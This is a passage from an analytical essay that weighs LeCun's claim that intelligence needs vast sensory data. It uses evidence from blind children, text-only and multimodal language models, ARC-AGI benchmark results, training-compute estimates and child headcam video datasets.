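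LeCun's reply is more convincing if it is about what people learn through touch. A blind child who drops a cup can feel it leave the hand and hear it hit the floor, and can learn about weight, shape and solidity by handling things. That would support his view that intelligence needs interaction with a rich environment. It would also mean about 10¹³ bytes can be enough, so a machine might need far less data than his original comparison suggests. These cases cannot show that much smaller amounts would be enough, because even a deafblind child receives a tenth of the data the table lists for the three senses combined.

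### What these people still have

Blind and deafblind people also have two advantages that an isolated machine would lack: a sense of touch and the language of people who can see and hear. The blind girl who understood "look" learned from a sighted mother, and Keller learned from a teacher who had regained much of her sight. A community whose members had all been blind throughout history might know much less about stars or distant mountains. A machine that reads human writing shares the advantage of language, but it cannot feel water from a pump as Keller did.

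The other is a brain that evolved in animals with working senses. Landau and Gleitman compare blind children with deaf children whose hearing parents did not use sign language. The deaf children invented their own gesture systems, which developed in much the same order and at much the same pace as ordinary language. Landau and Gleitman infer that children are born with a rough framework for language, which helps them cope with very different kinds of input.

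The layout of the brain also suggests some inherited structure. According to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, regions that process scenes in sighted people are active in blind people when they imagine finding their way or hear words for large objects. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found distinct patterns of activity for living things in people born blind, even though they judged the similarity of birds differently from sighted people. Touch and language, rather than inheritance, might produce some of this organisation. But a machine's designers would have to build in whatever structure children inherit, or the machine would have to learn it from more training data. A machine may therefore have to learn more than a blind child's modest sensory data would suggest.

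People born blind still refute the version of premise 4 that says general intelligence requires vision. But they have all felt, moved and acted in the world since birth, so their example can't refute the version that requires some sensory experience.

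## What machines trained mainly on text can and cannot do

A language model trained only on text has never felt, heard or moved, so it tests premise 4 more strictly than people born blind do. Few of the strongest models still learn only from text. The leading ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also take images, so their successes can't show what text alone would have achieved.

### A strong model without pictures

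DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is an exception. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists its input and output as text and puts its training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek could have trained the model on pictures without letting users enter any, but it would have had little reason to.

The closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro is Kimi K2.6, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which came out in the same month and accepts images and video. Both networks use only a small part of themselves for each token. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers, according to handyai in *Model Drop*, and Kimi uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion, according to LLM Reference's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4*. The table shows the two companies' published scores, as collected in Codersera's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4* (2026). The last row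 is an overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models.

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek V4 Pro (text only) | Kimi K2.6 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer and harder repairs | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90.1 | 90.5 |
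| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 37.7 | 54.0 |
| Artificial Analysis index | A combination of tests | 52 | 54 |

The models score within four points of each other in five of the six rows. In the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi leads by 16 points. About two in five of the exam's questions are mathematical. The lead is large enough to matter if both models were run with similar tools, but it may reflect skill at searching the web and running programs, and some of the questions include pictures.

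ARC-AGI-2 is a better test of reasoning about something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, so it holds at most about 3,000 bits. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in its *Results* that an August 2026 version of V4 Pro solved 61.3 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model that takes images, got the same score. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a vision-language model, got 1.9 per cent, so training on pictures is not enough to produce this ability.

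OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent. Its lead could come from training on images, but also from more computation, better text or more practice on similar puzzles. Practice could have raised V4 Pro's score too. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes that leading models have trained on large numbers of such puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbering of the colours, although nobody had given it that numbering.

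The comparison with Kimi has similar limits. V4 Pro is more than 50% larger than Kimi, and the extra size may have made up for the lack of pictures. The companies also used different texts and training methods, whereas an ideal test would compare two models that differ only in visual input. Still, V4 Pro's scores show that a model can reach this level of coding and scientific reasoning without pictures.

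Text-only models were still improving as of April 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored ten points higher on the Artificial Analysis index than the company's previous text-only model, V3.2. LeCun's view implies that such gains will end, but not at what level.

### What text leaves out

Training mainly on text does seem to weaken some kinds of knowledge. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared how people and language models rate words. Volunteers in earlier research had rated thousands of words for how pleasant the thing named is, how easily it brings a picture to mind, how strongly people experience it by touch or smell, and how much it involves moving the hands or feet. The researchers had models rate words on the same scales and measured how closely the answers agreed.

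The models came close to people on emotion and on how easily a word brings up a picture, but did noticeably worse on the senses and movement. The journal version (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested about 4,400 words and found the weakest agreement on movement. Models also trained on images agreed better with people on visual features, so missing sensory data probably causes part of the gap. But Xu and colleagues did not expect each addition of sensory data to bring the same improvement, and suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts.

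It is less clear that the gap harms reasoning. A model may be wrong about how much dancing involves the feet and still calculate correctly whether a hall is big enough for forty dancers.

The gap extends to abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of such concepts. People often mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The 21 models in the study drew on a different mix of properties, and the difference was large and consistent. Yet the researchers found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life. The models evidently have some of this knowledge but use it differently from people. Training on pictures might not change that, because abstract concepts such as freedom can't be photographed.

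Text also contains more information about the visual world than one might expect. *The Grounding Gap* cites work by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who recovered some of the structure of human colour perception from models trained only on text. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, which a text-only model can produce by writing code that draws the shapes. He called V4 Pro's bicycle solid, apart from jagged spokes and a slightly squashed frame. The pelican had an enormous body and only one wing.

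In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han and colleagues at Meta (2025) studied where this visual knowledge comes from. They trained language models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, and only then connected them to an image-processing system and trained them to use it. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of processor time. Because they varied the text themselves, their experiments give much stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of commercial models would.

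They found that the models had acquired two separate abilities from text, one for perceiving what is in a picture and one for reasoning about it. The reasoning ability came mainly from computer code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving as the models trained on more of this material. It also carried over to pictures, so learning to follow proofs apparently helps a model reason about a picture of a kitchen, even though proofs contain no information about what kitchens look like. This supports Chalmers's expectation that reasoning does not depend much on the format of the data. It does not show that text can replace images, because the models still needed images before they could identify what a picture showed.

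### Games with 16,384 bits per frame

Science questions and programming problems resemble things that people have written about. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test what a system does when it has no such writing to draw on. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and assumed only that players have what they call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals.

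Nothing on the screen changes until the player moves, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than quick perception. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. At 4 bits per cell, a frame holds at most 16,384 bits, or about 2 kilobytes. One optic nerve, at the lower estimate of 10 million bits per second, delivers that much in less than two milliseconds. A game of a thousand frames would come to about 2 megabytes, which is what two eyes deliver in one second on LeCun's estimate. The useful data is smaller still, since most cells stay the same from one frame to the next.

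A machine that takes *a* moves to finish a level that people typically finish in *h* gets (*h*/*a*)² of the credit, with a cap slightly above full marks, so taking twice as many moves as people earns a quarter of the credit. About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human standard, and people solved every game. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference:

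- In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.
- The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9 per cent, at a slightly lower reasoning setting.

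Both runs used games that the foundation keeps private. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2 per cent in the Standard set-up. Remembering earlier conclusions mattered far more than extra reasoning at each turn. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

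By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize had added GPT-6.2 to its list with a score of 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 97.72 per cent. The September version of GPT-6 has a score of 99.95 per cent on that list, which matches the result with the Provider Adapter. The newer scores are therefore probably comparable with that result, not with the score of 62.7 per cent.

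These results refute the claim that solving an unfamiliar problem always requires a large sensory stream while the solver works on it. They are weaker evidence about whether learning requires one, because the top models had images in their training, and ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for the text-only V4 Pro. Working from a tiny stream can also take a lot of processing, as shown by Astra's best run, which cost almost $19,000.

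Astra's results also bear on LeCun's claim that language models plan very poorly because they cannot predict the results of actions. Astra wrote its own shorthand for each game, noting the player's position, the effect of each control and the moves it planned. These notes are a world model in symbols, and they were good enough for Astra to beat most people. LeCun could reply that symbols suit a grid with fixed rules unusually well but do not suit a physical setting such as a kitchen. ARC Prize similarly notes that the games are far simpler than the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

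Training on similar games may account for some of the progress. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, The Decoder noted that the company had not explained the gain. The magazine called targeted training a plausible factor and reported narrower gains on independent tests. If models have been trained on thousands of similar games, each test game is a new example of a familiar type.

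### Why models got lost

A low score on a visual puzzle can reflect a lack of memory rather than poor senses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the unpublished games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had solved hard mathematical problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to memory. The test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a frame's 4,096 cells, that leaves room for at most 42 frames.

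OpenAI reran the public games with both problems corrected, and the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, but Astra's results in ARC Prize's two set-ups confirm that memory matters a great deal. The frames were the same size throughout, so more sensory data cannot explain the improvement.

Harsidak Singh Banwait, an independent researcher, thinks perception is the main problem. The models in these tests receive each frame as text, so they have to reconstruct a two-dimensional scene from a long sequence of numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of a maze game. Given only the numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves, kept running into walls and never reached the goal. Given a picture of the same board, it reached the goal in 12 to 24 moves. When it also had a written description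 of the layout and could write programs to search for a route, it needed six moves, compared with about ten for a person.

Banwait ran this test only once, so the exact results mean little, but a difference of this size is probably real. The picture and the numbers described the same board, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. Gemini's earlier training on images helped by teaching it to find walls and paths in a picture, which it could not do with a list of numbers.

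But a machine does not have to learn this from images. Banwait wrote an ordinary program that works out which places the player can reach, which areas are enclosed and which shapes match. It learns nothing from data and takes about 35 milliseconds per frame on one processor core. On 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop it, the program always described the geometry correctly, but it guessed what the objects were for correctly only 6 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of guess. A player has to make a move in the game to find out whether a coloured square is a door or a key, because a sharper picture would not show the difference.

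In another of Banwait's tests, Gemini failed a harder level when it had only screenshots, but finished it in six moves when given a written briefing on what each object did. Banwait attributes the failure to perception. It could equally be a failure to discover the rules, since the briefing supplied facts that nobody could learn from a single picture. A larger test also gives his view less support. Another model played all 25 public games and scored 59.4 per cent without the program's briefing and 63.5 per cent with it.

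The Decoder, however, reports that a leading model using specially written software scored 97.1 per cent on a game the software's makers already knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. If reading the grid had been the obstacle, the model should have failed at both. Astra's success also shows that a strong enough model can handle frames presented as text. Difficulty with number grids was therefore a weakness of some models in 2026, but not a permanent limit on machines that receive information about the world as symbols.

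Of these failures, the poor ratings for bodily movement are the clearest case of missing sensory experience. Pictures only partly remedy this, because watching a swimmer does not convey what swimming feels like.

### Borrowed perception

A machine trained on text may owe its success to the senses of the people who wrote that text. Nobody could have written that a dropped cup breaks unless somebody had seen, heard or felt it happen. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, while a fast typist produces ten bytes of text a second. By that estimate, a writer's brain receives at least 200,000 bytes for each byte typed, in addition to a lifetime of earlier experience.

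Most of those bytes showed the same desk and screen, so the objection is stronger when it rests on how people processed them than on how many there were. Before people wrote anything down, their brains had separated objects from backgrounds, noticed which events go together and decided what was worth mentioning. The sentence "the cup fell off the table" contains the results of all that processing, and a machine that learns from such sentences starts with those results. On this view, V4 Pro's scores are no evidence of intelligence without senses, because the model relied heavily on human perception.

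Critics of premise 4 can accept nearly all of this. The original argument was that digital machines cannot handle the volume of sensory data, but a machine that uses what people have already learned from their senses does not have to process that data itself. Similarly, once surveyors have measured the depth of the sea, any number of captains can steer by copies of the chart without measuring it again.

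Learning from text also takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each adjustable number in use. For V4 Pro, that is 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A single machine running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 300 years. Ten thousand such machines could do it in eleven days at full speed, or in about a month at a third of that speed. Training on this scale is expensive, but several companies can afford it.

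Critics of premise 4 have to concede that a text-trained machine depends on others for new information about the world. It cannot notice a crack in a bridge unless a person or an instrument reports it. Yet knowledge gathered by others can be enough for a single machine, and defenders of the premise have to accept this. They can still defend premise 4 as a claim about where knowledge originally comes from, but that claim does not make the volume of sensory data an obstacle to building the machine.

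There is still disagreement about how much machines can learn from what people have recorded. No text explained the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the models had to discover them by acting, although their ideas about objects and falling may have come from human writing or pictures. Other knowledge may never be written down. A cook can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but the instruction in a recipe is usually just "until smooth and elastic". A machine can use what people have written to plan a bakery, work out its costs and explain the chemistry of gluten, but it would probably need a sense of touch and some practice to knead the dough.

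## What it costs a machine to learn from sensory data

A machine that learns to knead dough by practice has to process its sensory data as it arrives and also learn from it. Onboard computers in driverless cars already keep up with the data from their cameras, so premise 3 is weak as a claim about the computation needed for processing. It could still be true of the computation needed for learning, if learning from as much data as a child receives took more than anyone could supply.

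### The price of four years of video

The four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake for 16,000 hours. Suppose a company films that many hours at a child's eye level and trains a model on the video. Training takes six operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number), so the total number of operations depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens in the video.

Google's Gemini models used to turn each frame of video into 258 tokens, according to the blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens a frame by default and 280 at high resolution. The table uses 70, 260 (rounded from 258) and 280 tokens a frame for a model with 100 billion parameters. The last column compares the result with the training of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ operations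 and calls the largest known training run.

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens in 16,000 hours | Operations to train | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 4 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1/200,000 |
| 1 | 260 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10²¹ | 1/56,000 |
| 30 | 260 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 1/1,900 |
| 30 | 280 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |

Estimates of training computation can be far off. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were nine times too high, its training would still have taken about 200 times as much computation as the video at 30 frames a second and 260 tokens a frame.

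A thousand H100 cards running at a third of their theoretical speed would finish that version in about nine days. At a rental price of $3 an hour per card, the bill would be about $675,000. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI lists a model with similar training computation at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. On those figures, the data centre could in theory process more than a thousand of these four-year videos a month.

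### What the sum leaves out

Turning a picture into tokens loses detail. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, examined this loss in SigLIP 2, an encoder that processes a picture in a series of layers. A simple classifier correctly identified the object in a photograph 12.8 per cent of the time using the first layer's output, and 86.3 per cent of the time using the last layer's. Over the same layers, the average squared error in reconstructing the photograph grew about sevenfold. The final tokens are good for identifying objects, but they may be too coarse for tasks that need fine detail, such as threading a needle.

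Google warned in earlier documentation that sampling video at one frame a second can miss the details of fast action. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* describes a newer mode that samples selected stretches of a video again at a higher frame rate. Like human attention, this mode can miss details in the stretches it does not select.

Treating each of the 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in LeCun's estimate as a separate token gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed to keep the detail. Training the same model on those tokens would take 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a seventh of the number used to train Grok 4. Based on the earlier count of nerve fibres, touch and hearing would increase the amount of data by a seventh.

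The model might also have to go through the video many times. A hundred passes at 30 frames a second would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 5 per cent of the number used to train Grok 4. Or the model might need many more parameters. With one for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, a single pass would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over half of the number used for Grok 4.

The amount of computation becomes prohibitive only if several of these assumptions are true at once. Training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters and a separate token for every byte would take 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations, about 140 times as many as Grok 4. An Epoch AI researcher estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 graphics processors. At that rate, 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations would take about 14 million. Epoch AI reports that the computation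 used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace it would grow 140-fold in a little over three years, but the growth is not guaranteed to continue.

The volume of a child's visual data is therefore no obstacle to training a large model on it today, unless the model has to be as big as the brain and process every byte separately. But the calculation doesn't show that the trained model would know what a four-year-old knows.

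### How much data vision needs

Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University, including LeCun, trained models on text and pictures together from the start. Most such models begin as trained language models and learn from pictures later, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from text and what from pictures. Tong's models learned to predict the next piece of text and to recover a picture's tokens after the researchers had mixed them with random noise. The encoder that made the tokens had already learned from captioned pictures, so the training did not start entirely from scratch.

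To find out how much data each kind of learning needs, the researchers used a method called IsoFLOP analysis:

1. Fix an amount of computation. For example, 6 × 10²⁰ operations are enough to train a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or two billion parameters on 50 billion tokens.
2. Train models of several sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows, and measure how badly each one predicts new data.
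3. Plot the error against the size of the model. Small models cannot learn enough, and large ones use up the budget before they have processed enough data, so the points form a valley. The bottom of a curve fitted to them gives the best size for that budget.
4. Repeat this with other budgets, and work out how quickly the best size and the best number of tokens grow.

The best number of training tokens grew in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. With a hundred times the computation, a model should have about 9 times the parameters and 11 times the tokens for language, and 5.5 times the parameters and 18 times the tokens for vision. The researchers extrapolate that going from a billion parameters to a trillion increases the need for visual data 51 times as much as the need for text. A design called a mixture of experts, in which each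 token passes through only part of the network, reduced the gap between the two powers from 0.10 to 0.05.

This result describes how best to divide a budget between model size and data. A defender of premise 3 could use it, but it does not establish how large the budget must be before a machine can see as well as a person. The researchers also measured visual error on still pictures, and they compared models at budgets of up to about 10²¹ operations, 500,000 times less than Grok 4's, so the figure for a trillion parameters is a long extrapolation.

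Tong and colleagues also found that training a model on both pictures and text can improve its performance with each. A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than one trained on the same amount of text alone, although adding pictures may slightly worsen the prediction of less familiar kinds of text. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions and answers about pictures, plus 80 billion of ordinary text, video or captioned pictures, did better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions and answers alone. Adding text clearly improved the pictures that a model generated, but adding pictures made little difference to its command of language.

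### The same model with and without pictures

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong measured how much computation it takes to add pictures to a language model's training. They trained models of six sizes, the largest using three billion parameters for each token. All the models learned from 250 billion tokens of text, and some also learned from up to 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. The researchers used the IsoFLOP method and checked its results by pooling the training records of all the models and taking the lowest error at each level of computation.

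A model trained on both text and pictures needed somewhat more total computation to match a text-only model at predicting plain text. The increase was about 4.7 per cent when the pictures amounted to 10 per cent of the text, and 16.9 per cent when they amounted to 30 per cent.

These experiments counted errors only on text, including the text next to pictures, so they don't directly test Tong and colleagues' result for vision. They do suggest caution about the exact powers. For plain text, Wu and colleagues found that the best number of tokens grew with the budget to the power of about 0.35, well below the 0.53 that Tong and colleagues found. For the material with pictures, the power rose from 0.314 to 0.378 as the share of that material increased. Like the earlier result, this rise points towards a greater need for data, but the values depend heavily on how the researchers set up the training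 and what they measured.

An October follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, came close to the ideal comparison of two models that differ only in visual input. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, giving one model in each pair the pictures and the other blank tokens in their place.

Training on pictures made almost no difference to performance on plain text. The two models' errors never differed by more than about 0.13 per cent, and their average scores on 15 language tests were close. On the text that accompanied pictures, replacing the pictures with blank tokens raised the error by 3.35 per cent at the smallest training budget and 8.09 per cent at the largest, so pictures became more useful as training grew.

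The researchers then asked spatial questions in words alone, such as where a route leads or how to stack blocks in a given order. The largest model got 44.25 per cent right if it had trained with pictures and 39.87 per cent if it had not. LeCun can fairly cite this gap of about four points as evidence that pictures teach something about space that the text did not teach as well. But model size made a larger difference. Without pictures, the score rose by about 25 points from the smallest model, which got 15.10 per cent right, to the largest.

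The four-point advantage is also less certain than it looks. It did not grow steadily with model size, and was 3.62 points for the second-smallest model but only about 1.2 points for two of the larger ones. All these models are small by current standards, and they learned from still pictures, which cannot show how things move. A larger model trained on video might gain much more, or it might learn the same things from its text.

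### Recordings from children's heads

The SAYCam dataset differs from a collection of captioned pictures because it was recorded by cameras that three children wore on their heads for one or two hours a week, from about 6 to 32 months of age. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives the totals for the three children as 221, 141 and 137 hours. The longest is only 1.4 per cent of the hours a child has spent awake by age four.

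Even so, a model can learn some words from these recordings. Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one child, with transcripts of what people said to the child. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and dissimilar otherwise. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that the model learned which words go with which objects and could apply them to new examples. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, extended the experiment to all three children, and found that the result still held.

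BabyView is a larger collection, with 863 hours of video from 31 children in its 2025 version, but its average of 28 hours per child is still far short of a whole childhood. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two common kinds of vision-language model on BabyView and on three other collections of roughly the same size. They then tested whether the models could match nouns, adjectives and eight types of sentence to the right pictures. Models trained on captioned pictures came close to a standard model trained on a vast amount of web data, but those trained on BabyView did little better than guessing.

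The amount of data cannot explain that difference, since the researchers kept it similar. Their explanation is that people around a child seldom describe what the child is looking at. To measure this, they scored how well the words matched the picture at each moment, then shuffled the words and scored them again. If shuffling makes no difference, the result is 0, and if it separates the two sets of scores completely, the result is 1. They did this with two different scoring models:

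| Collection | Match between words and pictures |
|---|---|
| Captioned pictures | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 to 0.42 |
| BabyView | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The scoring models learned mainly from tidier material and may miss some matches in shaky video filmed from a toddler's height. But the gap is very large, and it arises because parents often talk about things the camera isn't filming. For example, a parent may say "shall we go and see Granny?" while the camera is pointed at a shoe.

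Researchers can make learning from recordings easier by selecting the useful moments. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours, using another model to find clips where the speech matched the picture. A child doesn't have this filter, but can follow a parent's gaze, point at things and ask for their names. A model trained on recordings can't do any of this, because the parent in the video is responding to someone else.

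The same recordings are much more useful for learning to see. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes BabyZWM, a model trained only on 868 hours of BabyView video, or about three months of a child's waking life, without labels or practice on particular tasks. After training it, the researchers got answers by comparing its predictions, for example of how the scene would change after an action. They report that it was competitive with leading models that had learned from labelled examples, across a wide range of visual tasks.

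BabyZWM makes it hard to argue that a machine needs 10¹⁴ bytes of data to learn to see well. Whether it needs that much to learn words is still open, and Lin and colleagues have set up a public competition to settle the question. Entrants must train their models on BabyView, with no other pictures or text. If they substantially close the gap to models trained on web data, the obstacle was the learning method. If everyone fails, the recordings may contain too little information, or entrants may not have found the right method.

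Such a success would not prove that children learn the same way. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* cites Jeffrey Bowers, who argued in 2025 that differences between how these models train and how children learn undermine any conclusions about human cognition. A model can train on the same hour of video a hundred times in shuffled order, whereas a child experiences that hour once. The objection matters for psychology but doesn't affect whether the machine works.

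### What video does not record

A world model has to predict the results of actions, but most existing video has no numerical record of the actions. For example, when a child wearing a head camera squeezes a sponge, the camera films the sponge but does not record how hard the child squeezes.

V-JEPA 2 (Assran et al., 2025) applies LeCun's approach to video and uses the resulting model for planning. Tong and colleagues point out that this and similar systems still need recordings of actions from the kind of setting in which they will plan, so the team tested how few such recordings a model needs.

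In their navigation task, the model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, then predicts the next view. To plan a route, a program tries 120 sequences of eight moves in the model, repeatedly adjusts the most promising ones, and chooses the sequence whose predicted final view is most like a picture of the destination. The researchers scored each plan by how far it strayed from the correct path, so their results don't measure how often trips succeeded.

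Ordinary video was more useful than extra recordings from robots. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. In another test, with the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, taking one per cent (two billion tokens) from robots worked nearly as well as taking any larger share.

Navigation is an unusually favourable case, so the shortage of action data still matters for some other robot tasks. Moving forward or turning changes the whole picture in a regular way, so a model can learn most of the effect from any video with a moving camera. Video can't replace practice for kneading, because two hands that look the same can press with very different force.

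A robot that works eight hours a day would need five and a half years to collect 16,000 hours of practice, but a hundred robots could do it in 20 days. If each needed an operator at $30 an hour, the wages would come to $480,000, somewhat less than the computing bill in the earlier example. That much practice is therefore affordable, at least if a robot learns as much from each hour as a child does.

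If a machine instead needed a thousand times as much experience as a child, the example's training on ordinary video would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, about half as many as Grok 4's training. Robot practice would take 16 million hours, which ten thousand robots could collect in 200 days. The operators' wages would come to $480 million, plus the cost of the robots. A few large companies could pay that, so the data might be within reach even for a machine that learns very inefficiently.

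But money would not guarantee useful data. Ten thousand robots folding the same towels in the same warehouse would produce many hours of data with little variety. The baby in LeCun's highchair example learns more from each hour by choosing what to try. A robot could do something similar by choosing the actions whose results it predicts worst, but it would break things, and someone would have to keep putting objects back in place.

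Simulation avoids breakages and can run many copies of a robot at once. It works best where engineers can already calculate what will happen, as with a rigid block sliding down a ramp. Soft things such as dough and wet cloth are much harder to simulate accurately, and they are among the things robots most need to practise on.
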